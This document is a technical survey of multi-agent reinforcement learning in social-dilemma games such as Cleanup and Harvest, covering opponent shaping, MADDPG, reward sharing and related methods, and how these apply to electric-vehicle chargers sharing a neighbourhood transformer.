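Cleanup is a public-goods game in which apples grow only if the water supply is clean enough. Waste keeps collecting in a river some distance from the apple field, and each round starts with so much waste that nothing grows until somebody leaves the field to clean. All five players can eat the resulting apples, so each does best by staying in the field while others clean.

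Harvest is a commons game with a regrowth rule like the one in the twelve-agent experiment. The chance of a new apple is 5 percent per step with three or more apples nearby, 2 percent with two, 0.5 percent with one and zero with none. Agents cooperate by leaving the last apples in a patch unpicked.

To confirm that the games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues forced some players to cooperate or defect. In Harvest, they stopped some players from taking apples in areas with few apples. In Cleanup, they removed some players' ability to clean and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward. The resulting Schelling diagrams met the definition of a social dilemma.

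The selfish agents learned with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), in which a neural network both chooses actions and estimates future reward. They failed to reach good group outcomes in either game. Agents trained on individual rewards also earn nothing in the Clean Up version from SocialJax, a later set of such games.

Cleanup is a reasonable model of grid upkeep. A data centre that stays connected during a grid disturbance bears a risk for everyone's benefit, much as the cleaner gives up apples. The analogy breaks down because the players must clean the river themselves to get any apples, whereas a utility maintains the grid and bills everyone for it. Cleaning also always takes time away from collecting apples, but an electric car that waits until 2 a.m. to charge may give up nothing, in which case there is no dilemma.

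The apples in Harvest correspond to headroom, the grid's common-pool resource, but unused headroom doesn't produce more headroom. The capacity available at 3 a.m. is the same whether or not anyone held back earlier. The depletion in Harvest is closer to the gradual ageing of an overloaded transformer. Harvest also probably exaggerates the pressure that a fixed number of cars puts on a transformer, because a player can always use another apple, while a car stops charging once its battery is full.

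### Guilt and envy as extra rewards

Many people dislike unequal outcomes, including some that favour them. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt expressed this *inequity aversion* as a formula, which Hughes and colleagues adapted for learning agents. With N players, a player i that earns r_i has the utility

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Each sum runs over all other players j. The α term, often called envy, lowers the player's utility when others earn more. The β term, which corresponds to guilt in people, lowers it when the player earns more than others.

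Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. If one of five players earns 10 points and the others earn 6 each, guilt reduces the leader's utility from 10 to 9.8, while envy reduces each of the others' from 6 to 1. Players in these games eat apples at different moments, so the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

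Guilt helped most in Cleanup. In groups of five agents with the guilt term, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help there, because it motivates agents to fine the players who are ahead, and fines don't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, guilt made only a small difference. The gaps in reward between players depend on where the apples happen to be, so the guilt penalty is a poor guide to which apples to leave. Envy worked much better because envious agents fined others as they overharvested. One envious agent among five was enough to protect the apples, although the group lost much of its reward to fines.

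In both games, the extra penalty stopped helping when Hughes and colleagues delayed it. An immediate penalty works as an early warning for agents that have trouble linking an action to a shortage much later.

The designers changed the agents' objectives by adding a guilt term, so these results don't show selfish agents cooperating. A charger with this term would no longer simply minimise its owner's bill, and it would need information about its neighbours' outcomes. Agents with the term are also easy to exploit, so the method needed nearly every agent in the group to have it. A household that bought such a charger could end up waiting to charge for the benefit of households that hadn't.

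### Selfish agents that shape each other's learning

The best evidence against a pessimistic prediction comes from agents that keep their selfish rewards but account for the other agents' learning. This approach is called *opponent shaping*, although the other agents need not be enemies.

It began with LOLA, the method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their long-run payoffs. An ordinary or *naive* learner changes θ₁ in whichever direction raises V₁ fastest while θ₂ stays fixed. LOLA instead works out how the other agent will adjust θ₂ in its next learning step, and how a change in θ₁ would alter that adjustment. Its update is

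change in θ₁ = δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are the two agents' learning rates. The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much the other agent's policy matters to agent 1 with how agent 1's policy affects the other's learning. A partner learns to defect against an agent that cooperates unconditionally, but learns that cooperation brings more reward when the agent answers defection with defection.

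Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gives −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Pairs of LOLA agents learned *tit-for-tat* (cooperating first, then copying the other's last move) in 81 percent of cases, compared with 20.8 percent for naive learners. The average reward was −1.06 for LOLA agents and −1.98 for naive learners, so the naive learners defected almost all the time.

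The method also worked in the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins. When one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents took were of their own colour. But these agents had direct access to each other's neural network parameters. When agents had to estimate those parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60 percent, not far above the 50 percent expected from taking coins at random.

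*COLA* (2022) explains that LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes the other is a naive learner.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for why cooperation emerges anyway. The most profitable policy against a naive learner is extortion, in which a learning-aware agent trains its partner to cooperate more and then takes advantage of it. When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation until both cooperate. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

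Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern in a two-player version of Cleanup. Their agents divided the cleaning more fairly and fired at each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. Paired with a naive learner, they exploited it by leaving more of the cleaning to it, but it still earned more than it did alongside agents from the earlier methods.

The most important result for ordinary selfish agents comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026). Its agents use sequence models, neural networks that read the whole history of a game before each move. Each agent played half its training games with another learner and half with simple partners whose fixed rules varied at random, and it was not told which partner it had. The agents converged to cooperation in a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma without any special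 shaping term, even with a standard algorithm that rewarded each agent only for its own score.

The agents collapsed into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues either removed the varied partners or told each agent who its partner was. When partners are varied and unidentified, an agent has to work out during the game whom it is facing and adapt. This lets another agent influence it, and the two then put pressure on each other, as in the earlier experiments.

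This result undermines any general claim that selfish learners must end up defecting. It is weaker evidence about ten chargers sharing a street's transformer, because they can't identify which of them defected, as an agent in a two-player game always can. A charger trained against a fixed list of prices also lacks the varied partners that led to cooperation here.

The newest method also works without access to the other agent's internal workings. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce the learning rule itself. Two agents using the rule, called DUOS, cooperated in 99.8 percent of the final rounds of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a naive learner, DUOS was cooperating in only 16.4 percent of rounds by the end, while the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 percent. When DUOS played its final policy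 from the first match on, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 percent of rounds, so the gradual change in DUOS's behaviour had produced the higher cooperation.

If this carried over to a street, homes with the newer software might take turns with each other while a home with an older charger did most of the waiting. It is uncertain whether it would, because in the Coin Game the DUOS rule turned into ordinary learning, with no sign of shaping, and Lee and colleagues leave Cleanup and Harvest to future work.

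Shaping can also help with coordination failures. In the repeated Stag Hunt of *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), ordinary learners based on language models settled on the worse of the two equilibria in 90 percent of runs. An agent that shaped its partner's learning could guide the pair to the better one.

### Unfamiliar partners

Agents that trained together may do well only because they have adapted to each other. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, tests for this by placing trained agents among others they haven't encountered before. Chargers from different manufacturers would be in the same position when first installed on the same street.

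Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, used its Commons Harvest game, which has seven players and six apple patches. Their method changes how an agent judges its own actions. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent's average in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage A₁ with

A₁ + w × (agent 1's past advantages, discounted) × A₂

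where A₂ is the other agent's advantage and w is a constant. If the interaction has gone well for agent 1 so far, the extra term reinforces actions that benefit the other agent. If it has gone badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the other agent, and the resulting behaviour resembles tit-for-tat. With more than two agents, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds up the advantages of all the others.

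In the test, five copies of the trained agent shared the field with two unfamiliar agents that exploited it. The five copies averaged 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a reference agent trained for a billion steps scores 1. No other method averaged more than 0.94. The trained agents kept more apple patches alive for longer, despite the two exploiters.

This is the most encouraging result for a shared resource with more than two users, but there are reasons for caution. The score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. Training also uses the other players' rewards, which competing manufacturers would be unlikely to share. When Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce Advantage Alignment for a tournament of two-player games, their version failed their checks and they left it out.

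That tournament shows that sophisticated agents can do badly when paired with each other. DUOS had the highest total score in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma even though it lost six of its eight match-ups, because mutual cooperation earns more than a narrow win at a low score. In Chicken, however, it met M-FOS and SHAPER, two older shaping methods that had trained only against naive learners. Neither they nor DUOS gave way, so they mostly crashed. Two fast chargers that had each learned to make a neighbour slow down could trip their shared circuit in the same way, although each would work well beside a simpler one.

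### From apples to a feeder

Simulated games are useful for showing how incentives and learning interact. The twelve agents in the apple field did worse as they became better harvesters, then recovered through conflict. An equilibrium calculation could predict overuse, but not that sequence. The games also allow experiments that would be hard to run on a real street, such as removing the ability to punish or changing one agent's partners while everything else stays the same.

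These games can't supply the payoffs of a real *feeder*, the line that carries power from a substation into a neighbourhood. In Gathering, changing how fast the apples returned, which the game's designers control, was enough to make peaceful players aggressive. For chargers on a feeder, somebody has to measure the equivalent numbers, which are how much an owner loses from a delay, how much of the cost of transformer wear that owner is billed for, and how often the cars need power at the same time.

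Learning in a garage would also be much slower. At one decision every 15 minutes, the 40 million training steps in Gathering would take more than 1,100 years. A manufacturer would have to train such an agent in a simulator and might then install it with a fixed policy. Neighbouring agents could no longer change that policy, but they could still influence the agent's behaviour if it adapts to recent events, as the sequence models do.

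A Schelling diagram can also be drawn for a realistic model of a feeder. A researcher can program some chargers to wait and the rest to start at once, then plot what each group pays at every possible split. If starting at once is always cheaper for the individual, even though everyone would pay less if all waited than if none did, the agents have a reason to free-ride. If the two cost lines cross, at least part of the problem is coordination. If the lines coincide, both choices cost the same, and the software's default start time determines whether the transformer overloads.

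## What centralised training changes and what it leaves in place

A manufacturer that trains chargers in a simulator can give them information they won't have in a garage, such as what every other charger on the street is doing. This approach, called *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE), lets agents use information about the whole group during training, but afterwards each acts only on its own observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes CTDE as the most common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

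*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), one of the first deep-learning methods of this kind. It was designed for agents whose goals may conflict, so it looks like a natural choice for chargers that serve different households. MADDPG makes it easier for agents to learn alongside other learners, but each agent still pursues its own reward.

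### How MADDPG works

When neighbouring chargers are learning too, a start time that worked well last week may stop working. This *non-stationarity* is a particular problem for methods such as DQN, which store past experiences and keep learning from them after the neighbours' behaviour has changed.

Noise is a further difficulty. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, N agents each pick one of two actions at random and earn a reward only if all the actions match. The chance that a single trial pushes the agents' policies in the right direction is proportional to 0.5^N, so it is 256 times smaller with ten agents than with two.

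MADDPG gives each agent two neural networks. The *actor* is the agent's policy, which turns its own observation o_i into an action a_i. The *critic*, Q_i, estimates the agent's long-run reward, and its inputs are the actions of all the agents and information x about the whole situation, such as everybody's observations. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act, and the training program stores the observations, the actions, each agent's reward and the observations that follow.
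2. For each stored step, the program calculates a target for agent i's critic: y = r_i + γ × Q_i(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′). Here r_i is agent i's reward, x′ is the situation that followed, and a₁′ to a_N′ are the actions that the agents' policies would choose there. (The program uses slightly out-of-date copies of the networks for this, which keeps learning stable.)
3. It adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q_i(x, a₁, …, a_N) and y.
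4. It adjusts the actor. The critic shows whether a slightly higher or lower a_i would raise agent i's estimated reward if the others' actions stayed the same, and the actor's parameters shift so that it chooses such an action more closely next time.

After training, the critics are no longer needed, and only the actors go into the chargers.

Including everyone's actions deals with the non-stationarity because the same actions in the same situation have the same consequences, whatever policies produced them. The transformer's load at 1 a.m. depends on which cars are charging, not on why they started. Future rewards still depend on how the others will behave, so step 2 needs their policies. Lowe and colleagues consider this a mild requirement in a simulator. Where those policies aren't available, each agent can learn a model of the others from their observations and actions. *A Modular Perspective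 for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that the requirement comes from the form of MADDPG's critic. Some other methods with centralised critics don't need the other agents' policies.

### Whose reward the critic estimates

The target in step 2 contains r_i, the reward of agent i alone. The early-evening game from the ten-home street shows what follows from this. Each delay avoids $1.00 of transformer wear, which the ten households share, and costs the delaying household $0.20. Let a_i be the fraction of its charging that car i delays, from 0 to 1. A perfect critic for agent i would learn

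Q_i = 0.10 × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀) − 0.20 × a_i

If a_i rises by one unit, Q_i changes by 0.10 − 0.20, or −$0.10, whatever the other nine do. Step 4 therefore pushes the actor towards charging immediately. The critic accurately estimates how much the neighbours' delays are worth to agent i, but in step 4 agent i can change only its own delay.

If the reward r_i were replaced with the total for all ten households and the algorithm were left unchanged, the critic would learn 0.80 × (a₁ + … + a₁₀). The same step would then push every actor towards delaying, with a slope of +$0.80.

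Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG with a separate critic for each agent so that agents could have any rewards, including opposed ones. A better critic may even make free-riding easier to learn, because it separates the effect of an agent's own choices from the effect of its neighbours' choices.

A centralised critic helps less with coordination failures than it might seem to. In the overnight game, a critic with access to all ten start times can learn which time slots are crowded. But in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved that centralised and decentralised critics change the policies in the same direction on average if they work from the agents' histories of observations and actions. The actor can't observe what the others are doing, so its updates have to average over their behaviour in either case.

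Lyu and colleagues conclude that a centralised critic can't solve the cooperation problems of decentralised learners. It also makes individual updates noisier, although its estimates may be easier to learn. They found no significant difference in performance on most of the popular benchmarks they tried. Their proof assumes that agents share a reward, but the averaging argument doesn't seem to depend on whose reward the critic estimates, so the result probably holds for individual rewards too.

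They also warn that using the simulator's true state in the critic in place of the agents' histories can bias the updates, and they advise giving the critic both. Leaving out the histories is tempting with a feeder simulator, because the transformer's exact load is always available.

### Few direct tests

Published tests of MADDPG with individual rewards in Cleanup, Harvest or similar dilemmas are hard to find. Researchers have mostly applied this family of methods to other problems. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* focuses its analysis of MADDPG on a navigation task, whose reward it classifies as cooperative. *Role Play* (2024) compared several algorithms in two-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup, but trained the baselines on collective rewards because those algorithms weren't designed for mixed-motive games.

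Indirect evidence agrees with the calculation above and supports the prediction that MADDPG agents with personal objectives would free-ride, but it doesn't replace a direct test. *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing* (Jin, Wei and Montana, 2025) lists MADDPG among the methods in which each agent seeks to maximise its own return, and notes that this may miss the collective optimum in a social dilemma. In the four-player Cleanup game in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), methods that relied heavily on individual rewards failed to learn effectively.

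### One reward for the whole team

Other CTDE methods train all the agents on a common reward. Value decomposition networks (VDN) give each agent its own estimate Q_i, based only on its own observations and action, and train the estimates so that their sum predicts the team's reward:

Q_team = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + Q₂(o₂, a₂) + … + Q_N(o_N, a_N)

The sum is largest when every term is largest, so each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others. This suits the early-evening game, where every delay adds $0.80 to the group's total regardless of the other delays, but it suits the overnight game less well. A car that starts charging at 1 a.m. causes no wear if two others are charging, but $1.00 of wear if three are.

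MAPPO is a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that keeps each change to a policy small. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues describe MAPPO as training two separate networks, an actor and a critic, which identical agents can share. In MAPPO's usual, cooperative form, the critic uses information about all the agents to estimate their common reward.

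A common reward removes the reason to free-ride, but it makes learning harder. In Cleanup, an agent with an individual reward gets a point for each apple it eats. With a common reward, it gets a point for each apple any agent eats, and must work out which of its own actions, if any, contributed, a difficulty known as the *credit-assignment problem*. On the street, one delay adds $0.80 to the total, but if the other nine cars each delay at random on half of all nights, their choices typically move the total by about $1.20 either way. With a hundred homes, the typical swing would be about $4.

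In the related *lazy-agent problem*, an agent may learn to do nothing while its teammates earn the reward for everyone. This is a coordination failure, because an agent with a common reward would earn more by helping but has failed to learn to do so. From outside, it looks just like free-riding, so engineers who find an idle agent need to know how it is rewarded before they choose a remedy.

### Sharing part of the reward

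Designers don't have to choose between an individual reward and a common one. With *reward exchange*, each of n agents keeps a proportion s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then learns from

s × r_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

Each agent receives its individual reward if s is 1, and an equal share of the total reward if s is 1/n, which amounts to a common reward.

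Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the range in between with *SocialJax*, a set of nine social-dilemma games that run fast enough on graphics processors to make hundreds of millions of training steps practical. The agents learned independently using PPO, with no centralised critic. Guo and colleagues describe each setting by the ratio of what an agent gains when another player earns a point to what it gains when it earns the point itself. In the seven-player games, a ratio of 0.5 means that an agent keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the other six. The table shows mean returns.

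| Game (players) | Individual reward | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up (7) | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open (7) | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Harvest: Closed (7) | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Harvest: Partnership (7) | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 |
| Coins (2) | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Coop Mining (6) | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
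| Mushrooms (5) | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Gift Refinement (5) | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena (5) | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 |

With the same learning algorithm, changing only the reward raised the score in Clean Up from 0 to 970 and in Harvest: Open from 67 to 420. This is the clearest evidence that the reward matters more than centralised training.

In Clean Up, a ratio of 0.5 did almost twice as well as a common reward. This difference is large even given the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 340 at the ratio of 0.5 and 90 under the common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit assignment easier. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) also found that agents could earn over 30 percent more when they partly pursued personal or small-team goals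 than when they all pursued the whole population's goal.

In Harvest: Open and Gift Refinement, players got the best results only with a common reward. In Gift Refinement, tokens triple in number when a player gives them away, but the receiver doesn't have to give anything back. In Harvest: Open, a single selfish player among cooperators did severe damage, because it took the last apple in each patch and nothing grew back. A lone selfish charger is less dangerous, because it can't permanently deplete headroom.

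SocialJax also includes MAPPO, which did well in Clean Up and Mushrooms. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its access to information from all the agents, and say its centralised value function helps encourage prosocial behaviour. But their appendix shows that MAPPO was set to use shared rewards in Clean Up, so the value function was estimating a common reward. Comparing MAPPO with selfish independent learners therefore can't separate the effect of the centralised value function from that of the shared rewards.

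Independent learners with a common reward are a fairer comparison. MAPPO's training was less stable than theirs, and it did worse in Harvest: Partnership and Gift Refinement. According to the same appendix, MAPPO can also run with individual rewards. That experiment would show whether a centralised critic reduces free-riding by itself.

VDN beat selfish independent learners in several games, including Coins and all three versions of Harvest, but did poorly in the harder dilemmas. Guo and colleagues attribute the poor results to VDN's simple sum of the agents' individual values, which can't represent complicated interactions between agents.

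They also tried giving agents a preference about how rewards compare, called *social value orientation*. An agent receives a penalty when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own differs from a target, expressed as an angle. At 0 degrees the agent aims to keep all the reward for itself, at 45 degrees to make rewards equal, and at 90 degrees to have all the reward go to the others. In Harvest: Open, agents that aimed for equality earned 68, even less than the 80 that fully selfish agents earned, while the most altruistic earned 255. This is probably because rewards are also equal when all the players have stripped the field. Similarly, a charger that aims only to do no better than its neighbours could meet that aim while the transformer is overloaded.

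### How much concern for others a game requires

A game's *self-interest level* is the largest proportion of its own reward that each agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate. When the level is high, agents need only a little concern for others to cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate it for games too complex to solve on paper, in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*.

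In the early-evening game, a delay costs the agent's household a net $0.10 and gives each of the nine others $0.10. With reward exchange, the agent's reward changes by −0.10s + 0.10(1 − s), where s is the share of its own reward that each agent keeps. This change is positive if s is below 0.5, so the self-interest level is 0.5. At that level, an agent values a neighbour's dollar at only about 11 cents of its own. If waiting cost $0.50 instead of $0.20, the level would fall to 0.2, and the agent would have to value a neighbour's dollar at about 44 cents.

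Willis and colleagues first trained selfish agents in seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup, adding players one at a time. In Harvest, groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, but with five to seven players the harvest collapsed. This is the small-group effect that Olson described. Willis and colleagues then lowered s step by step until the selfish agents' performance was close to its maximum.

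The estimated self-interest level was between 0.29 and 0.33 for Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Cleanup. At the lower figures, an agent values another player's apple at 40 percent of its own in Harvest and at half in Cleanup. The test was demanding because the agents started with selfish habits, so they had to abandon a bad equilibrium rather than just avoid one. In one recorded Cleanup group, a player began cleaning full-time, picked no apples and received only its share of everyone else's.

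The estimates depend on the version of the game and on how the agents learn. Harvest: Open in SocialJax needed a common reward, while Willis and colleagues resolved a similar Harvest game with much less sharing. Idle agents are also not always a problem. When Willis and colleagues reduced s to about one seventh in Harvest, the group would have earned more if one skilled agent had done all the harvesting while the other six stayed idle in a corner.

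A third game, Externality Mushrooms, was not a social dilemma. Players can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everybody. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so each agent would earn more for itself by eating green ones. Agents that learned in a full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones arrives many steps later and they failed to discover it. Agents did learn to eat green ones when Willis and colleagues added players gradually, and reward exchange brought no further improvement. Similarly, when selfish learners overload a transformer in a grid simulation, the cause could be a failure to learn rather than a conflict between individual and shared interests.

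*The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) uses a different measure with a similar name. The *selfishness level* is the smallest weight α that makes the best joint outcome an equilibrium when each player adds α times the group's total to its own payoff. It is 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 0 and 4, and zero for a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. The self-interest level is stricter because it requires agents to prefer cooperation even when others defect. To meet it in the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 1, 0 and 3, agents can keep at most two thirds of their own reward.

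### Programs written for the group's benefit

A designer can have a language model write agents' policies as code instead of training the agents by trial and error. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had one language model write a Python program for all the players in Cleanup or Gathering. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly revised the first model's instructions, helper code and feedback, keeping only revisions that improved a chosen measure of the group's welfare.

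When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs and the goal was the highest total reward, the total per step in ten-player Cleanup rose from 1.93 to 3.20. But the programs made some agents clean permanently. Agents lose a point for cleaning in this version, and the worst-off agent finished with an average of −211. When the goal was instead to maximise the worst-off agent's reward, that agent earned 290 and the total fell only to 3.16. Most of these programs rotated the cleaning by agent number and time, much as the fishers at Alanya rotated their sites. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the writer, the same change of goal reduced the total more, from 3.12 to 2.57.

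In four-player Gathering, programs designed to maximise the total reward gave the players nearly equal rewards without any such rule. Gallego argues that this is because all the players face the same temptation in Gathering, whereas in Cleanup somebody has to give up reward to clean. Overnight charging is closer to Gathering if every car is ready by morning, while early-evening delays are closer to Cleanup.

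A single program with full information about the game controlled all of these agents, so they did not have to overcome an incentive to free-ride. For this reason, Gallego calls their cooperation a result of joint optimisation, not an equilibrium among self-interested agents. The results show what a single designer could achieve for a group that had already agreed to follow one plan.

### Rival vendors and unwilling users

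Ten chargers on a real street may come from several manufacturers. Amato notes that CTDE requires a separate training phase in which agents can share information. Without one, agents have to learn independently while they operate. Rival companies could in principle build a common simulator, and each could keep its own neural network. Guo and colleagues found that independent learners did essentially as well with separate networks as with a shared one. The companies would still have to agree on a reward, and Radke and colleagues doubt that fully prosocial agents are possible when different manufacturers design them.

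Privacy is another obstacle. MADDPG's training needs every agent's observations and actions, which for car chargers on a street would include when each family comes home and how far it drives. Jin and colleagues give the example of a smart grid whose users may not want to share their rewards or policies with one another or with a central coordinator. In their method, agents share only suggestions about how the others should act and the probabilities of their own actions. The method matched or beat others that share more information in most of their tests, which included small versions of Cleanup and Harvest. But each agent still has to consider its neighbours' suggestions, and a charger that only minimises its owner's bill has no reason to.

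The owner's choice of objective is a harder problem. Suppose nine households on the street install chargers that maximise the group's total, and those chargers delay charging every evening. The tenth household gets $0.90 a night if it keeps a selfish charger and $0.80 if it switches to one like theirs. The incentive to free-ride has moved from the charger's nightly decision to the owner's choice of charger or setting.

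Reward exchange has the same weakness if households can decline to take part. Willis and colleagues treat it as a contract that all agents have signed. If nine households sign and one doesn't, the nine still delay and get $0.70 each, while the outsider gets $0.90. A contract that takes effect only when all ten sign would solve this, because a household that refused would get nothing.

### One operator for many chargers

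A single company could both train the agents together and choose their common reward. It might be a manufacturer with many customers, or an *aggregator*, a firm that controls many households' devices and manages their combined demand. Electricity suppliers that schedule their customers' charging already have part of this control.

Such an operator would delay cars even if it controlled only part of the street. Suppose it controls m of the ten chargers and minimises its customers' combined cost. Each delay costs one customer $0.20 and saves the operator's customers $0.10 × m in total. With three homes, the saving is $0.30, so the operator delays all three cars even if the rest of the street free-rides. Three operators with three or four homes each would therefore produce full cooperation without any agreement between them.

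The operator would also have less need for sophisticated agents. If it can communicate with every charger throughout the night, it can send out a timetable, and decentralised execution is useful mainly as a backup if the connection fails.

This solution depends on what the operator is paid for. A company that earns money by buying electricity at the cheapest hour, and pays nothing for transformer wear, would train its whole fleet to start charging at that hour. The common reward would then cause the overload, even with all the chargers cooperating perfectly. An operator would also need to rotate delays among households, or pay any household it always delays, to keep customers willing to take part. If each operator has only one or two homes on the street, a delay brings its customers no net gain, so the incentive to free-ride remains.

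## Simulations of learning agents on electricity networks

A simulation can test for free-riding on a network if its agents serve only their owners and the researchers also work out the best joint plan for comparison. Most simulations of car charging and home energy don't meet both conditions. Many include the network's interest in the agents' rewards, which largely determines in advance whether the agents will respect the network's limits.

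### Twenty cars and one transformer

Rate, Le Guern and colleagues (2026), in *Smart charging of large fleets of Electric Vehicles*, trained agents on a purely personal objective. On a price scale from 0 to 1, an agent earns 1 minus the price for every time slot in which its car charges. The fleet has 20 cars, which share one transformer. They arrive at around 9 a.m., stay for seven to ten hours and need to reach 80 percent charge. Electricity is cheapest when solar output is highest.

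The capacity limit caps how many cars can charge at once. If too many try, the only penalty is that the simulator disconnects the excess at random, and those cars have to find another slot.

Rate and colleagues compared two families of independent learners. Bandit algorithms estimate each time slot's reward and pick the most promising slots. The main one, LinTS (linear Thompson sampling), also uses the date, the time and the forecast price. Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO train a neural network whose inputs also include the battery level and the time remaining. The baseline was a "greedy" program that just picks the cheapest slots.

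The greedy program was optimal when there was room for all 20 cars and price information was exact. It did worst when capacity was scarce, because every car tried to charge in the same slots and many left without enough charge. PPO and related algorithms earned slightly more than LinTS when only 20 to 30 percent of the cars could charge at once, and they left fewer batteries undercharged at capacities between 20 and 50 percent. LinTS learned much faster and did better when capacity was plentiful.

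In a fleet of ten PPO cars and ten LinTS cars, with capacity at 30 percent, the LinTS cars quickly found a good schedule. Their rewards then fell as the PPO cars learned to work around the slots that LinTS favoured. The PPO cars took about 500 simulated days to get ahead. A household's results could therefore get worse because of its neighbours' software, even if its own charger works as before.

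These results don't show whether the cars were free-riding. Suppose two cars need one slot each and only one can charge at a time. The last slot of the day is worth 1 point and the one before it 0.4. If both cars wait for the last slot, each gets it half the time and averages 0.5 points. Neither would gain by switching to the earlier slot, although both would average 0.7 if they took turns using the last one. If the earlier slot were worth 0.6, a car would gain by switching, so the same crowding would be a coordination failure rather than free-riding. Rate and colleagues also didn't compute the best joint schedule under congestion, which is needed to measure how much the cars lost by crowding.

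### A direct test of centralised training

Shojaeighadikolaei, Talata and Hashemi (2024), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Control*, applied MADDPG, in which each agent's critic sees all the agents during training, to cars on a shared transformer. They compared it with independent agents whose critics use only their own observations. They call the centralised version cooperative, but each agent's reward covers only its own car:

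reward = −α₁ × price × own charging power − α₂ × (missing charge)² − a penalty for leaving with too little charge

Here α₁ and α₂ are fixed weights. The transformer has no hard capacity limit in the model, so its capacity matters only through the price, which rises with the total load L as aL² + bL + c.

The groups had 3, 5, 10 or 20 cars and trained for 10,000 charging sessions. In the ten-car group, centralised training reduced fluctuations in the average charging rate by at least 36 percent. Charging costs were about 9.1 percent lower on average. In larger groups, the worst-performing independent learner was further behind the best one.

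The two methods used different learning rates and network settings, so tuning may explain part of the gap. They also reached similar average rewards. Lyu and colleagues proved that the two kinds of critic have the same average effect on the policies, and Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues extended the proof to this type of algorithm. The cost saving is therefore better evidence that centralised training helps agents learn than that it makes them less selfish.

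### A price that rises with total demand

The pricing rule in that study also makes free-riding less likely. In the simplest version, the price per unit is L², where L is the total load, and ten identical cars share the load equally. If one car draws an extra unit, its owner pays L² for that unit and, because the price rises, another (L/10) × 2L for the car's other charging, for a total of 1.2L². The whole group pays an extra L² + L × 2L, or 3L², so the owner bears only 40 percent of the added cost.

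This problem is less serious than it would be if the agent chose how much energy to buy, because a car needs a fixed amount by morning and the agent chooses only when to buy it. A selfish agent then prefers the same hours as an ideal planner, as in the charging games that Paccagnan and colleagues analysed. If all the cars are plugged in for the same period and only the bill matters, both spread the charging evenly.

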